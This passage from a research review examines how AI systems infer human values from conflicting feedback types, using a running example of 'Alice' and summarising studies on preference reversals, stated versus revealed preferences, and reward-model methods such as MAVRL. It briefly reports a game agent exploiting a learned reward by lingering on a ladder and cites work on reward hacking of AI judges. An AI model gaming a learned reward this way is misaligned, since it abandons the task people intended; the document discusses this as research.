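The program gives the queue almost as many points as the cake because the queue nearly always leads to cake. If Alice could remain in the queue, the program would keep her there to collect 16.8 points per step, while she would actually lose 1 point per step. The best plan would earn her an average of 1.1. Marklund and colleagues point to a real case in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key.

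Comparing the clips with demonstrations can expose this error, because Alice always leaves the queue once she can have cake. The researcher can then show her the same queue on a day when the bakery has sold out. If she no longer prefers the clip that ends in the queue, she valued the queue only as a way to get cake. Longer clips also help, because they show more of what she anticipates. They may not be enough, since Marklund and colleagues show that even a slight mixture of V and reward can lead to the same bad plan.

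*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret and the program mistakes their judgements for reward. Marklund and colleagues report that this mistake leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the program learns the judgements exactly, but that small inaccuracies led agents to perform badly in practice. The consequences therefore depend on whether people judge decisions or expected results.

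Without chance events, those two explanations predict the same answers for clips with the same starting point. The delivery game had no chance events, so Knox and colleagues' data can't show which explanation is right. To distinguish them, we could ask Alice to compare two clips, one in which someone buys a lottery ticket that is a bad bet and wins, and one in which someone keeps the money. She will prefer the first if she judges results and the second if she judges decisions.

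### Options that the person never considered

With implicit choices, the program may be wrong about what the person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging, but the shopper didn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

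An outdated list of options can even reverse the inference. Suppose a booking site has only two flights left, one that costs 8 dollars and takes 8 hours and another that costs 9 dollars and takes 9 hours, and Alice books the first. The program's outdated list includes her flight and a 3-dollar, 3-hour flight, but not the 9-dollar one. The program compares two reward functions, one that subtracts a point for every dollar and hour and one that adds a point for each. With β at 0.1, it infers odds of 2.7 to 1 that she likes paying more and flying longer. With the correct list, it would have inferred odds of 1.2 to 1 that she dislikes both.

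Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in four grids containing a goal and some lava. A typical error had no effect on how well the robot behaved, but the average harm depended on how the assumed choice set differed from the real one:

| Best option overall | The robot's assumed choice set | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Available to the person | Includes some of the person's options and misses others | −0.001 |
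| Not available to the person | Includes all the person's options | 0.228 |
| Not available to the person | Includes some of the person's options and misses others | 2.059 |

The last row includes cases like Alice's booking, in which the person picks the best option from a bad set but the robot infers that they picked the worst. The largest loss in that row was 24.7. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes such cases less likely. If the program's flight list had contained all three flights, the odds in favour of the wrong reward function would have fallen from 2.7 to 1.75, so a larger set reduces the error here but doesn't remove it.

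In a separate simulation, the person had a more realistic blind spot and considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed the person had also considered avoiding the lava by never going to the goal. Because the person's route crossed lava, the robot misjudged how much the person minded it and then behaved worse.

Sometimes a wrong choice set is obvious because the person does something that the program treated as impossible. If Alice had booked the 9-dollar flight, her booking would have shown that the program's list was wrong. Otherwise, one sign is a preference that appears only where the program had to guess the options. Alice's booking records might suggest that she likes expensive flights, while her comparisons, where the app shows her both options, never do. Showing her the missing option would test this. If the shopper takes the dull pack once someone points it out,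 the flashy packaging only attracted attention. If the shopper still buys the flashy pack, the choice set was probably not the problem.

### Statements made for effect, and what they leave out

If Alice says "toast" partly to impress her friends, the choice rule should include the value she places on their approval as well as on the food. Suppose she gets whichever food she names, her preferred food is worth 1 point more to her than the other, and saying "toast" also wins approval worth 2 points. With β at 2, she says "toast" with a probability of 0.88 if she prefers cake and 0.998 if she prefers toast. Her statement then favours toast by only 1.13 to 1, compared with 7.4 to 1 if the rule leaves out approval. If she said "cake" instead, that would favour cake by 48 to 1, because she would be giving up her friends' approval to say it.

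If she is trying to impress people, her statements should differ from her private choices in the direction her audience admires, and change with the audience. A researcher can ask her again in private, or let her answer decide more lunches. If it decided the next ten, a cake-lover who said "toast" would lose 10 points and still earn only 2 points of approval.

These follow-ups can also help tell whether Alice was trying to impress her friends or gave in to temptation. Either would explain why she says she wants toast but eats cake. If she gave in to temptation, she should still ask for toast when she has to choose in private and well in advance. If she was trying to impress her friends, she should ask for cake instead.

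Even in private, people may tailor what they tell an AI system to influence what it learns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed that an AI system would learn from them. Some overrode their own judgements to teach the system the norms they thought it should follow. So Alice might tell her assistant "toast" because she wants it to encourage healthy eating, even if nobody else will hear her.

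Speakers also leave out what they expect the listener to know. When Alice asks for the shortest flight, she may take for granted that nobody would pay 9 dollars to save an hour. If she meant the shortest flight under 5 dollars, her words refer to the 2-dollar flight, which she booked. The error is then in the grounding, because the program mapped her words to the 9-dollar flight.

An omission of this kind should cause conflict only when the unstated condition matters. When flights have similar prices, Alice should book the shortest, as she said she wanted. If she had asked for the shortest flight only to seem busy and important, she might ignore flight time even when prices were equal. The researcher can also tell her the facts and ask again: "The shortest flight costs 9 dollars. Do you still want it?" If she says no, the grounding was wrong. If she says yes, the researcher should look more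 closely at the booking, including whether she saw the 9-dollar flight.

### When two feedback types outvote a third

If two feedback types conflict, collecting a third and siding with the majority works well if the types go wrong independently. Suppose each gives the wrong answer to a two-way question 20% of the time. Two types can agree against the third either because only the third is wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, or because only the third is right, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The majority is then right 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 80% of the time.

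Now suppose that the two types in the majority always go wrong together, because they depend on the same faulty assumption. Both possibilities then have a probability of 0.16, and the majority is right only half the time. If the third type is wrong only 10% of the time, the majority is right just 31% of the time, and the researcher would do better to trust the minority. The vote would not reveal a fault common to all three types.

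In the bakery example, the researcher could produce either majority by choosing what to collect. If Alice rated the two trips at home, her ratings would agree with her comparison, because she is patient when she makes both. Records of her other walks would agree with her trip to the kiosk, because she is impatient on all of them. Neither would show whether the program had the right discount factor for her walks.

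A third type of evidence may also leave the conflict unresolved. For example, Alice's choice of the 6-dollar flight over the 1-dollar flight is compatible with both her booking and her request for the shortest flight.

A better choice is a third type of evidence that avoids the suspected faults of the first two. If Alice's cake lunches are misleading, the cause is probably temptation at the counter, and if her remark about toast is misleading, it is probably a wish to impress her friends. The researcher could ask her to order next week's lunches on Sunday, in private, from a menu that lists both foods. If she orders toast, temptation becomes the better explanation for her cake lunches. If she orders cake, the remark is more likely to be misleading, unless her friends only talk to her about lunch on days when she has already decided to eat well.

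## How consistent people are across ways of asking

The follow-up tests for Alice assume that she has one set of values, and that each way of asking captures it more or less accurately. Psychologists and economists have been testing that assumption for more than fifty years by asking people about the same options in different ways. Some of the disagreements they found between people's answers are too one-sided to be random error, but their size depends heavily on the questions.

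### Choosing between bets and pricing them

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. One was a safe bet, such as a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2 dollars. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price they would sell it for. If both answers came from one reward function, people would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen.

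In the first experiment, 173 students did this for six pairs, with imaginary money. These are the shares of all their answers:

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

After choosing the safe bet, students priced the long shot higher 83% of the time, but after choosing the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. Economists and psychologists call this pattern preference reversal. Students reported preferences just as strong for the choices they later reversed as for those they didn't, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

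Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether carelessness could explain the table. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and makes random mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another rate when pricing. This is much like giving each feedback type its own β. The two error rates then cancel out of the calculation, and the table determines p:

p(1 − p) = (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / [(0.085 + 0.459) − (0.425 + 0.031)] ≈ 0.29

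But p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, which it reaches at p = 0.5, so no value of p fits. Even at p = 0.5, the model implies that the two kinds of reversal are equally common, but in the table one is about 14 times as common as the other. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

A second experiment, with 66 people and 49 pairs of bets, showed where the disagreement comes from. The amounts people could lose predicted which bet they chose but had no such effect on their prices. They chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the bigger loss, and 34% of the time when it carried the smaller one. The amounts they could win affected their prices but not their choices. A program that learned from the choices would infer that people care about losses and hardly notice the size of a prize, while one that learned from the prices would infer the opposite. As with Alice's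 dollars per hour of flying, adjusting β cannot reconcile the two sets of weights.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and then adjusting down too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting number. In their first experiment, selling prices for the long shots were on average $3.56 above the average payoff, while those for the safe bets were 7 cents below it.

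The third experiment used real winnings and a roulette wheel. The 14 students made every choice and named every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final round. When they chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. The researchers then interviewed 11 of them and tried to persuade them to change their inconsistent answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three only after the researchers explained how someone could exploit them, and two refused to change anything.

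In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview, a student had chosen the safe bet three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. Someone could exploit this by selling him the long shot for 550 points, swapping it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and then buying the safe bet from him for 400. He would again own neither bet but have 150 fewer points, and the cycle could repeat. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and his choices, he said yes.

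The pattern also appears outside student samples. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments designed to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. But the reversals survived their changes to the method, as Collins and James (2015) recount.

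Practice seems to make people more consistent. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, still observed preference reversals the first time people took part in an experimental market, but were able to make them less common. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went in both directions about equally, as one would expect from random error.

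### What people say and what they do

Bets are unfamiliar to many people, so comparing what people say with what they do in everyday life may be more relevant to AI systems. Economists have made many such comparisons. In a contingent valuation survey, they ask people how much they would pay for something without a market price, such as cleaner air or a day's fishing. They can also estimate the same value from behaviour, such as how far anglers travel or how much more people pay for houses on quiet streets.

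Carson, Flores and colleagues (1996), in *Contingent Valuation and Revealed Preference Methodologies*, found 83 studies that estimated what people would pay both by asking them and by looking at their behaviour. The studies contained 616 comparisons between the two estimates. The ratio of the survey estimate to the behavioural estimate had a mean of 0.89 and a median of 0.75. When each study counted equally, the mean was 0.92 and the median 0.94. People therefore said they would pay somewhat less than their behaviour implied, but usually not much less.

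A few extreme comparisons have a large effect on the averages. When the behavioural value is divided by the survey value instead, Carson and colleagues report an average of 5.67, which makes the behavioural values look more than five times as large. The median is safer because it implies nearly the same difference in both directions (0.75 and 1.34). They also report a rank correlation of 0.78 between the two kinds of estimate. But the goods ranged from a day's fishing to the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people accept for small risks of death. With a range that wide, two methods could disagree by a factor of two about every good and still put most of them in the same order.

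Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers interpret the behaviour. In 1986, Smith, Desvousges and Fisher set out to show how much an analyst's assumptions affect both kinds of estimate. Their work supplied four of the ten highest ratios in the collection and seven of the ten lowest. The gap also depended on how economists inferred values from behaviour. Survey values were a little less than 40% lower than estimates from house prices, but on average they were indistinguishable from the results of simulated or actual markets. In some of those markets, however, people had a strong incentive to let others pay, which would have lowered the behavioural values.

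Carson and colleagues left out ordinary private goods, the compensation people would demand for giving something up, and predictions of future behaviour, such as the hypothetical wetland trips that Azevedo and colleagues studied. Their figures are also group averages. If Alice overstated what she would pay for a day's fishing and her neighbour understated what he would pay by the same amount, the survey average would look accurate.

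Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compared what each person said they valued with what their choices implied. In two studies, each with 300 American recruits, people made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. The homes differed in nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the same weights from the choices. The correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other. It averaged 0.57 in a third study, in which people chose between films and had to watch the trailer for one they had picked.

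About half of the people in the home studies had an easy task, because they used only one attribute and merely had to name it. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82, and the correlation for films was 0.52. The researchers also showed other people all of someone's choices and paid them to work out that person's weights. These observers did worse, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their priorities that an outsider cannot easily infer from their choices, which is a reason to collect verbal statements as well. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision researchers to predict the result for homes, their average guess was only 0.44.

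People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which mental shortcuts they had used, if any, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Only 40% of people had weighed all the attributes in the way standard choice models assume. Earlier studies of self-knowledge assumed that everyone did, and Morris and colleagues think this probably distorted the studies' estimates of how much people know about their own choices. Some of the gap those studies found between what people said and what they chose may therefore have come from an incorrect model of how people choose.

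These were good conditions for self-report. The researchers named the attributes, which avoided the trouble Chen and colleagues had matching people's stated priorities to measurable features of text. They also told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Even so, individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no personal characteristic the researchers measured reliably predicted it. A high average correlation is therefore little help in deciding whether to believe Alice in particular.

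In these studies, people also reported only how they had chosen, not whether they approved of their choices. If Alice always picks the sweetest lunch and says so, her report will match her choices perfectly, but neither will show whether she wishes she ate toast instead.

### Choices and expected happiness

Another way to compare answers is to ask what someone would choose and then which option would make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked most of their 2,699 respondents both questions about hypothetical decisions. In one decision, a job paying $80,000 a year allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and one paying $140,000 allows about 6.

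Overall, the two answers matched 83% of the time, and the mismatches mostly went in one direction. Among patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but would choose the money, while 1% expected to be happier with the money but would choose more sleep. Among students at Cornell University, the figures were 23% and 1%. In all seven decisions that set money against something else, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. When the students chose between an apple and an orange, only 5% of answers were mismatched, with no clear direction.

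Asking one person both questions might encourage them to look for a difference. The researchers also gave some people only the first question and others only the second. The average gap between the two questions was then 7.4 percentage points instead of 10.8, so roughly a third of the original gap may have come from asking the same person both questions.

People want things besides their own happiness, which explains much of what remained. The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status all helped to predict their choices, even after the researchers accounted for expected happiness. Happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other 11 aspects raised this only to 41%.

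The wording of the happiness question mattered too. In the Denver sample, answers about satisfaction with life disagreed with choices 11% of the time, compared with 17% for each of two questions about happiness. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, surveyed 561 medical students about their choice of residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. Again, life satisfaction implied trade-offs closer to the students' choices than felt happiness did. A program that treats "this would make me happier" as "I want this" makes a grounding error, although it would still infer the right choice for most of these decisions.

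### Ratings and rankings of chatbot answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compares ratings with rankings as feedback for training chatbots. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw two answers side by side and either picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers pooled the judgements of three workers in each format and converted the ratings into rankings, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied.

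Ratings and rankings gave the same result for only 40.6% of 500 pairs. Most of the mismatches were mild, with one format giving a tie and the other a winner (45.0% of all pairs). The formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both gave a winner. If the formats had been unrelated, they would have given opposite winners in half of those pairs and matched in about 33% of all pairs, so the connection between them was real but weak.

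Rankings from different workers did not match well either. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's ranking with the pooled ranking of the other three and found 62.7% agreement, under a more generous scoring rule that gives half a point when only one side calls a tie. Under the same rule, ratings and rankings agree 40.6 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1% of the time, so switching formats produced about as much disagreement as switching workers. The comparison is not quite fair to the workers, because pooled judgements should be steadier than one person's. The formats may well have caused some of the disagreement, but we can't tell how much from these figures. Different people did the rating and the ranking, so the mismatches aren't evidence that anyone contradicted themselves.

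One annotator, OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, judged about 42,000 pairs using both ratings and rankings. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time.

The format also affected which trained system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to select the best of 64 answers from a small language model. People judged the selected answers against those of a stronger model, and the researchers recorded how much the win rate improved over unselected answers:

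| How people judged the answers | Selected by the model trained on ratings | Selected by the model trained on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Ratings | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

Each format favoured the model trained on that format, though with 553 test instructions, the 0.7-point difference in the second row is too small to mean much. More importantly, the model trained on rankings led by about 6 points when people ranked the answers, but this lead disappeared when they rated them.

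These models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages may not carry over. GPT-4's ratings and rankings already disagreed less than GPT-3.5-Turbo's (50% against 58%, each with a margin of about 4 points). Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment is more recent, but it compared choices with written instructions, so it can't show whether the gap between ratings and rankings has narrowed.

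Newer AI annotators also show gaps between general principles and particular choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked language models 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then gave them concrete cases. On average, the rate at which GPT-4.1 endorsed a principle differed by 37 percentage points from the rate at which it followed it. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was 36 points. Some of this gap may come from the questions themselves. For example, one general question asked whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while the matching cases asked the model to play a character and pick someone.

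### Three explanations for the disagreements

One explanation for inconsistency across formats is that people have stable values that each format distorts differently. Another is that people often have no settled preference until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued for this view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). A third is that people judge by several legitimate standards, such as what tempts them now and what they endorse on reflection, and different questions draw on different standards.

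Suppose Alice picks cake at lunch and toast in the app. The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Stable values, biased answers | Constructed preferences | Several standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone points out the conflict | She recognises one answer as a mistake | She may change either answer, depending on how the person puts it | She stands by both |
| She practises with feedback | Her answers converge on the same food, whichever format she began with | Her answers may converge, but on a food that depends on where she began | Her answers stay apart |
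| Someone changes an irrelevant detail of the question | Her answers shift in a predictable direction around a fixed preference | Her preference itself shifts | Little changes unless the detail suggests a different standard |
| What the conflict refutes | The human model for at least one format | The assumption that one reward function lies behind both | The assumption that both formats ask about the same thing |

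Her answers alone can't show which of the first two explanations is right. Suppose her lunches put cake 1 point above toast and the app puts it 1 point below. If her values are stable, cake could really be 1 point better, with the app taking away 2, or toast could really be 1 point better, with the lunch counter adding 2 to cake. If her preferences are constructed, there is no true figure, only one for each situation. All three accounts predict the same lunches and the same taps in the app. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, except that here one of the candidates is that no single reward function exists.

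The evidence from follow-ups is mixed. Reversals that become rarer with practice suggest that people have a stable preference and learn to express it, but practice could also create the preference. To test this, a researcher could have one group start by pricing bets and another start by choosing between them, give both groups the same feedback, and see whether they end up with the same ranking of the bets.

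Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews are just as hard to interpret. The six students who changed an answer after a little persuasion may have noticed a mistake, or they may have given the experimenter the answer she seemed to want. One student said his valuation of the long shot had changed because he was no longer comparing it with anything, which sounds as if he was constructing the value when asked. Another described his choices and his prices as "two different models" and saw no need to change them.

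Grether and Plott wrote that, taken at face value, the reversals suggest that "no optimization principles of any sort" lie behind even the simplest human choices. Later evidence makes this extreme version of the second explanation implausible as a general account. People's choices matched their expected happiness 83% of the time, and their reports of what mattered to them in a home closely followed the weights in their choices. A milder version is still possible, in which someone with no prior view about kitchens and traffic settles on some weights in the first few trials, keeps to them for the rest, and then reports them accurately.

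The third explanation fits the happiness results best. Someone who takes the better-paid job while expecting to be happier in the other may want to support a family, and would then have no reason to withdraw either answer. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* gives the example of Norma, whose choices differ from her preferences. She would most like someone else to divide some money and give her all of it. But choosing that arrangement would make her feel responsible for the result, so she would instead divide the money herself, equally. An observer who learned only from her choices would wrongly conclude that an equal split is best for her.

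How a researcher should respond to a conflict depends on which explanation is right. If Alice's values are stable, the researcher can look for the faulty choice rule, choice set, grounding or belief, correct it, and expect the two inferences to agree. If she constructs her preferences, the assumption of a single unchanging reward function is false, so no choice rule can recover one, however accurately it describes her behaviour. Agreement between the inferences would also tell the researcher less, since the two questions might just have prompted the same answer. If she has several standards, both inferences may be correct, and the mistake was to combine them into one reward function.

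Benjamin and colleagues included a question in some surveys that could help identify this last case. After asking which option people would choose, they asked which one people would want themselves to choose. If Alice answers "cake" to the first and "toast" to the second, and gives the same answers a week later, her lunch choices and her remark were probably both sincere.

Different explanations can also hold for different parts of one person's life. Alice may have firm views about food, because she eats every day, and no view about the price of a bet on a roulette wheel. Before comparing two formats, a researcher could therefore ask her the same question twice in the same format, changing only something that shouldn't matter, such as which food the app lists first. If that changes her answer from toast to cake, a conflict between her answers in the app and what she eats for lunch is weak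 evidence about either human model.

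## Acting when the inferred values conflict

Alice's assistant may have to order her lunch before anyone knows why her statements conflict with her past lunch choices. It could average the reward functions inferred from each, infer a single reward function from all her feedback at once, or treat several reward functions as possible until it learns more. The best option depends on how the feedback went wrong, how bad a mistake would be and whether the assistant can ask her.

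### Averaging the inferred rewards

In the flight example, the reward function from Alice's words subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour, and the one from her past choices does the reverse. The average subtracts 5 points for each:

| Flight | From her words | From her past choices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| 2 dollars, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| 6 dollars, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
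| 9 dollars, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

The 2-dollar flight has the highest average reward, though neither reward function ranks it first. Choosing it is a sensible compromise if the value Alice really places on an hour lies between the two estimates.

But the result depends on the scale of the numbers. Multiplying every number from her past choices by 10 leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, yet the average then favours the 1-dollar flight. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) convert AI judges' scores to a common scale before averaging them. Averaging then reduces the errors that judges make separately but keeps any error they share.

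Averaging two reward functions can also discard something they agree on, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues show. Suppose one gives 10 points for cake, the other gives 10 for toast, and neither includes a term for walking. The café next door sells both foods. A restaurant an hour's walk away serves a platter with a smaller portion of each, worth 6 points under either reward function. Alice's best choice under either one is to stay next door, but their average gives 5 points to cake, 5 to toast and 6 to the platter, so maximizing it means walking to the restaurant.

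*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* averaged six reward models, with mixed results. It also tried giving more weight to the more certain models, but warned that the certainty estimates might be unreliable. Weighting by certainty could make things worse for Alice, because ten cake lunches in a row would make a model very certain even if temptation explained all of them.

### One reward function for all the feedback

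The MAVRL system of Baur and colleagues avoids the problem of matching scales by training one reward function on all the feedback. Every feedback type trains the system's central neural network, the reward encoder, which takes a state and an action and returns a mean and a variance for the reward. The mean is the best estimate, and the variance measures its uncertainty.

A second network estimates the long-run value of each action, meaning the total reward someone could collect by taking it and then acting as well as possible. MAVRL connects the two networks to the feedback through four likelihoods:

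- For preferences, which are comparisons of two trajectories, it uses the Boltzmann formula.
- For demonstrations, it applies the Boltzmann formula at every step and compares the long-run values of the available actions.
- For ratings, it uses the cut-off points described earlier and allows for some random error in the person's judgement. On a three-point scale with cut-offs at 0 and 2, a trajectory worth 1 point gets the middle rating 46% of the time.
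- For stops, it assumes that the chance of stopping the agent at a given step is 1 − exp(−λ · D). Here D is how far the agent's actions so far have fallen short of the best ones, with older mistakes counting for less, and λ is how quickly the person loses patience. With λ = 0.5, a shortfall of 1 point gives a 39% chance of stopping, and 2 points give 63%.

Training adjusts both networks to maximise one objective:

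log-likelihood of preferences + demonstrations + ratings + stops − λ₁ · (distance from the prior) + λ₂ · (consistency of the two networks)

The distance term keeps each reward estimate near a starting distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 unless the feedback justifies moving it. The consistency term is highest when an action's reward equals its long-run value minus the discounted value of the next action. Without the consistency term, demonstrations and stops could train the second network without affecting the reward encoder.

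Baur and colleagues say an advantage of their approach is that the designer doesn't have to choose how much each feedback type should count. But the designer still has to set β for preferences and demonstrations and λ for stops, or give the program a way to infer them. As with Alice's remark about toast, a higher assumed β gives a feedback type more influence, so the weights now depend on the parameters of the human models.

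In the main tests, simulated people gave feedback based on a known reward function. Baur and colleagues then trained an agent on the inferred reward function and scored it from 0, for random behaviour, to 100, for an agent trained on the true reward. They compared MAVRL with an average of separately trained reward models in three small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing task:

| Environment | Averaging | MAVRL |
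|---|---|---|
| Grid with a single distant goal | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a cliff | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with traps | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| Spacecraft landing | 59.9 | 93.5 |

The researchers attribute the gap to differences in scale and shaping between the separate models, and to information that is useful only when a program analyzes all the feedback together. These results show that joint inference combines compatible feedback better than simple averaging does, but not how it handles a person like Alice, because one reward function generated all the feedback.

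Systems that used more types of feedback also received more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues limited every system to 64 pieces of feedback on the grids, preferences alone scored 70.0 with the distant goal and 74.5 with the traps, compared with 52.9 and 46.3 for all four types together.

### When one feedback type is wrong

Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when MAVRL's human models are wrong. For preferences, they set the simulated person's β to 0.01 while MAVRL assumed 5. Between two options 1 point apart, the person picked the better one 50.2% of the time, but MAVRL expected 99.3%. For demonstrations, the true β was 0.1 and the assumed one was 10. They also added noise to the ratings and made the person much slower to stop the agent than MAVRL assumed. This is the share of its normal performance that MAVRL kept when it learned from all four types:

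| Corrupted feedback | Grid with a cliff | Grid with a distant goal | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Ratings | 100% | 100% | 105% |
| Stops | 100% | 90% | 105% |
| Demonstrations | 38% | 50% | 77% |
| All four | 43% | 50% | 56% |

When preferences, ratings or stops were corrupted, the other types largely compensated. A system that learned only from the corrupted type sometimes kept as little as 10% of its performance. But in the first two grids, corrupting demonstrations did about as much damage as corrupting everything. Each figure is an average of only ten runs, with a standard error of 13 points for corrupted demonstrations on the cliff grid, so small differences mean little.

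Demonstrations had a surprisingly large effect, given that each grid had only one, alongside 64 preferences, 64 ratings and 256 stops. MAVRL assumed a β of 10, so it treated nearly random wandering as an almost perfect route. The published objective also averages the log-likelihood within each feedback type, which would give one demonstration as much influence as all 64 preferences.

Alice's lunches are demonstrations, so this weakness matters for her. Her case may also be harder than the test, because the test mostly made feedback noisier, while temptation pushes Alice towards cake at every lunch.

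Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse systematic errors of this kind in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. A program makes K attempts at a task and receives a comparison from each of M sources after every attempt. Each source's choice probabilities may differ from those of an ideal judge by up to ω in total over all the attempts. They prove that, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, a program that allows for these errors loses at most about √(K/M) + ω in reward. No program can guarantee a loss smaller than the larger of these two terms. A program that pools all the comparisons as if they were unbiased can lose about ω√K.

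With 10,000 attempts, four sources and ω = 20, these formulas give 70 for the careful program and 2,000 for the naive one. Adding sources reduces only the first term, √(K/M). If temptation shifts Alice's choice by the same amount at every lunch, ω grows in proportion to the number of lunches, so observing more lunches doesn't remove the error.

### How a joint answer can hide the conflict

Suppose Alice's bookings suggest that an hour is worth 1 dollar to her, and her statements suggest 9 dollars. The program assumes that each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 dollar. Multiplying the likelihoods gives an estimate of 5 dollars with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the program is 95% sure that the value is between 3.6 and 6.4 dollars. Neither her bookings nor her statements support any value in that range. If the two estimates were 4.5 and 5.5 dollars,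 the program would reach the same estimate and the same range.

*Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* (2016) traces such compromises to light-tailed distributions, like the normal distribution, under which large errors are almost impossible. Heavy-tailed distributions, like the Cauchy distribution, allow for occasional large errors. If the program uses a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1 dollar, the result has two peaks, at about 1.13 and 8.87 dollars, each 4.5 times as likely as 5 dollars. Joint inference can therefore preserve a conflict if the likelihoods allow for one source being badly wrong. But MAVRL's reward encoder describes each reward with a normal distribution, which has only one peak. The encoder could report more uncertainty about Alice's reward for cake, but not that the reward is probably either very high or very low.

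Another option is to limit a suspect source's influence on the result. Statisticians can cut the source off, so that it has no influence on the quantity it shares with the others. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) introduces a setting, η, that runs from 0 for a complete cut to 1 for ordinary Bayesian inference. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) explains that a value in between can be best when the trusted data are sparse, because a little information from a faulty source can then reduce uncertainty without adding much bias.

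A simple version for Alice raises the likelihood of her three cake lunches to the power η and leaves the likelihood of her one remark about toast unchanged. With β = 2 for both, the odds in favour of cake are e^(6η − 2). They are 55 to 1 at η = 1 and 2.7 to 1 at η = 0.5, while at η = 0 they become 7.4 to 1 in favour of toast. The designer has to decide which feedback type to distrust, but often nobody knows which one that should be.

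### Widening the uncertainty

Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a program to become less certain when two reward functions conflict. Multiplying likelihoods can't do this, because rescaling the product into probabilities removes the information about how badly every candidate explains the evidence. Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), takes two reward functions and produces a distribution over many possible reward functions.

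They judge such a distribution by four desiderata, or desirable properties:

- **Mixed weights:** it should include every reward function that takes each weight from one input or the other, in case an error affected some weights and not others. For the flights, this includes subtracting 1 point per dollar, as Alice's words imply, and 1 per hour, as her past choices imply.
- **Intermediate trade-offs:** it should include every trade-off between those of the two inputs. Here, an hour could be worth anything from 0.11 to 9 dollars.
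- **Shared behaviour:** if both inputs lead to the same behaviour, most of the distribution should too. The strictest version applies this to each feature of the behaviour separately. If both inputs lead a robot to use soap when it washes dishes, it doesn't need to ask about soap.
- **Balance:** the behaviour that each input leads to should be about equally probable.

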